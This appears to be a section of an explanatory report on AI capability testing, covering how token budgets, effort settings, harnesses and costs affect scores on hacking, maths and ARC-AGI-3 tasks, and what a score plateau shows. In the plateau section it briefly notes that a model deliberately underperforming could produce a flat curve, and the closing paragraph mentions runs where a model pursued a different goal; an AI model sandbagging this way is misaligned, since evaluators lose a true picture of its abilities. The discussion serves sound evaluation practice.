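On hacking tasks, the score often keeps rising as the token budget grows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million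 tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 50 to 60 million tokens would add only 1.4 points. A tester could easily mistake this for a plateau, so testers should double the budget rather than raise it in small steps.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. It also finds that the tokens a task needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

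The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. So the constant cap that makes AISI's results comparable also hides part of the progress they are meant to track. AISI has not yet published the technical papers behind several of these findings, and it has tested the link between task length and tokens only on hacking and software tasks.

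Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for any run to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs runs that fail anyway. A customer can sensibly stop at the budget where it is lowest, but that budget doesn't mark the limit of the model's ability. In the Erdős tests, the main run cost about $10,000 per solved problem and all the attempts together about $44,000, yet the more expensive search found three more solutions.

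### Comparing models fairly

The easiest way to compare two models is to run them at the same named effort level, but this comparison is the hardest to defend because developers don't calibrate the levels against one another. Equal token budgets are better, but tokens differ in cost. *Agent in a Bottle* counts each output token as two uncached input tokens, and each cached input token, which the provider has already processed, as a tenth of an uncached one. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 400,000 uncached tokens and rereads 10 million cached tokens has handled 10.5 million tokens but used only 1.6 million of its weighted budget.

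Comparing models at equal cost uses prices as the weights, and cost is what a buyer cares about. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets a cost limit that the agents don't know about, so the same runs also give success rates at every lower limit. But costs depend on prices that companies set and change. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so $300 bought roughly half as many. METR also describes the reverse comparison, which fixes a target score and finds the least spending that reaches it. This gives no figure for a model that never reaches the target. In the Erdős tests, four of the five models would have no figure for a target of one solved problem.

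Harding and Sharadin favour comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. Identical conditions can hold one model back more than another, just as two people may not see equally well in the same dim light. This is the right principle for claims about ability, but it is easy to apply unevenly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison, which TNW had itself repeated, between Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

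Taking each model's best result also favors models that had more tries. Astra has 12 scores in the ARC-AGI-3 table, and the highest is probably partly luck, since max effort scored slightly below high. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on practice tasks and scoring the models on different ones. Publishing the whole range of scores also helps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this by connecting the points for one model at different reasoning levels.

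### What a plateau shows

If a model's score stays flat while the tester repeatedly doubles the budget and raises the effort setting, a small budget and a low setting probably don't explain the remaining failures, and raising either further is unlikely to help in that harness with those prompts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a roughly similar case, in which an agent barely improved when its token limit doubled.

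A plateau doesn't rule out success in other conditions. Astra's scores were flattening in the Standard harness even though the Provider Adapter would have raised them almost to the top. Every model AISI tested on the medical benchmark HealthBench levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI suggests that extra compute does little where an agent can't check its own work. If so, giving the agent a way to check its answers might raise the score even where more tokens would not. A model that deliberately underperforms could also produce a flat curve, because it wouldn't use the extra budget to succeed.

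Failure across a wider search is stronger evidence of inability. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by GPT-5 and other models in several harnesses. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 per cent, and Epoch estimated that more runs would probably not raise the figure above 70 per cent. That estimate applied only to the models of the time. Harding and Sharadin suggest brief further training as another check. Strictly, this creates a new model, but if a little training is enough to produce success, the original probably already had the ability.

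AISI wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a restricted test. A full report would also give the effort setting, the harness, what the model was told about its budget, the number of attempts, what ended each run, and how the tester treated runs in which the model pursued a different goal. For the Erdős problems, a tester might report that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra produced verified Lean proofs or disproofs for 2 of 68 conjectures, with one attempt per problem, $300 at real prices, and a display that understated its spending. The other attempts all ended at the spending limit, and later attempts with larger budgets solved three more.
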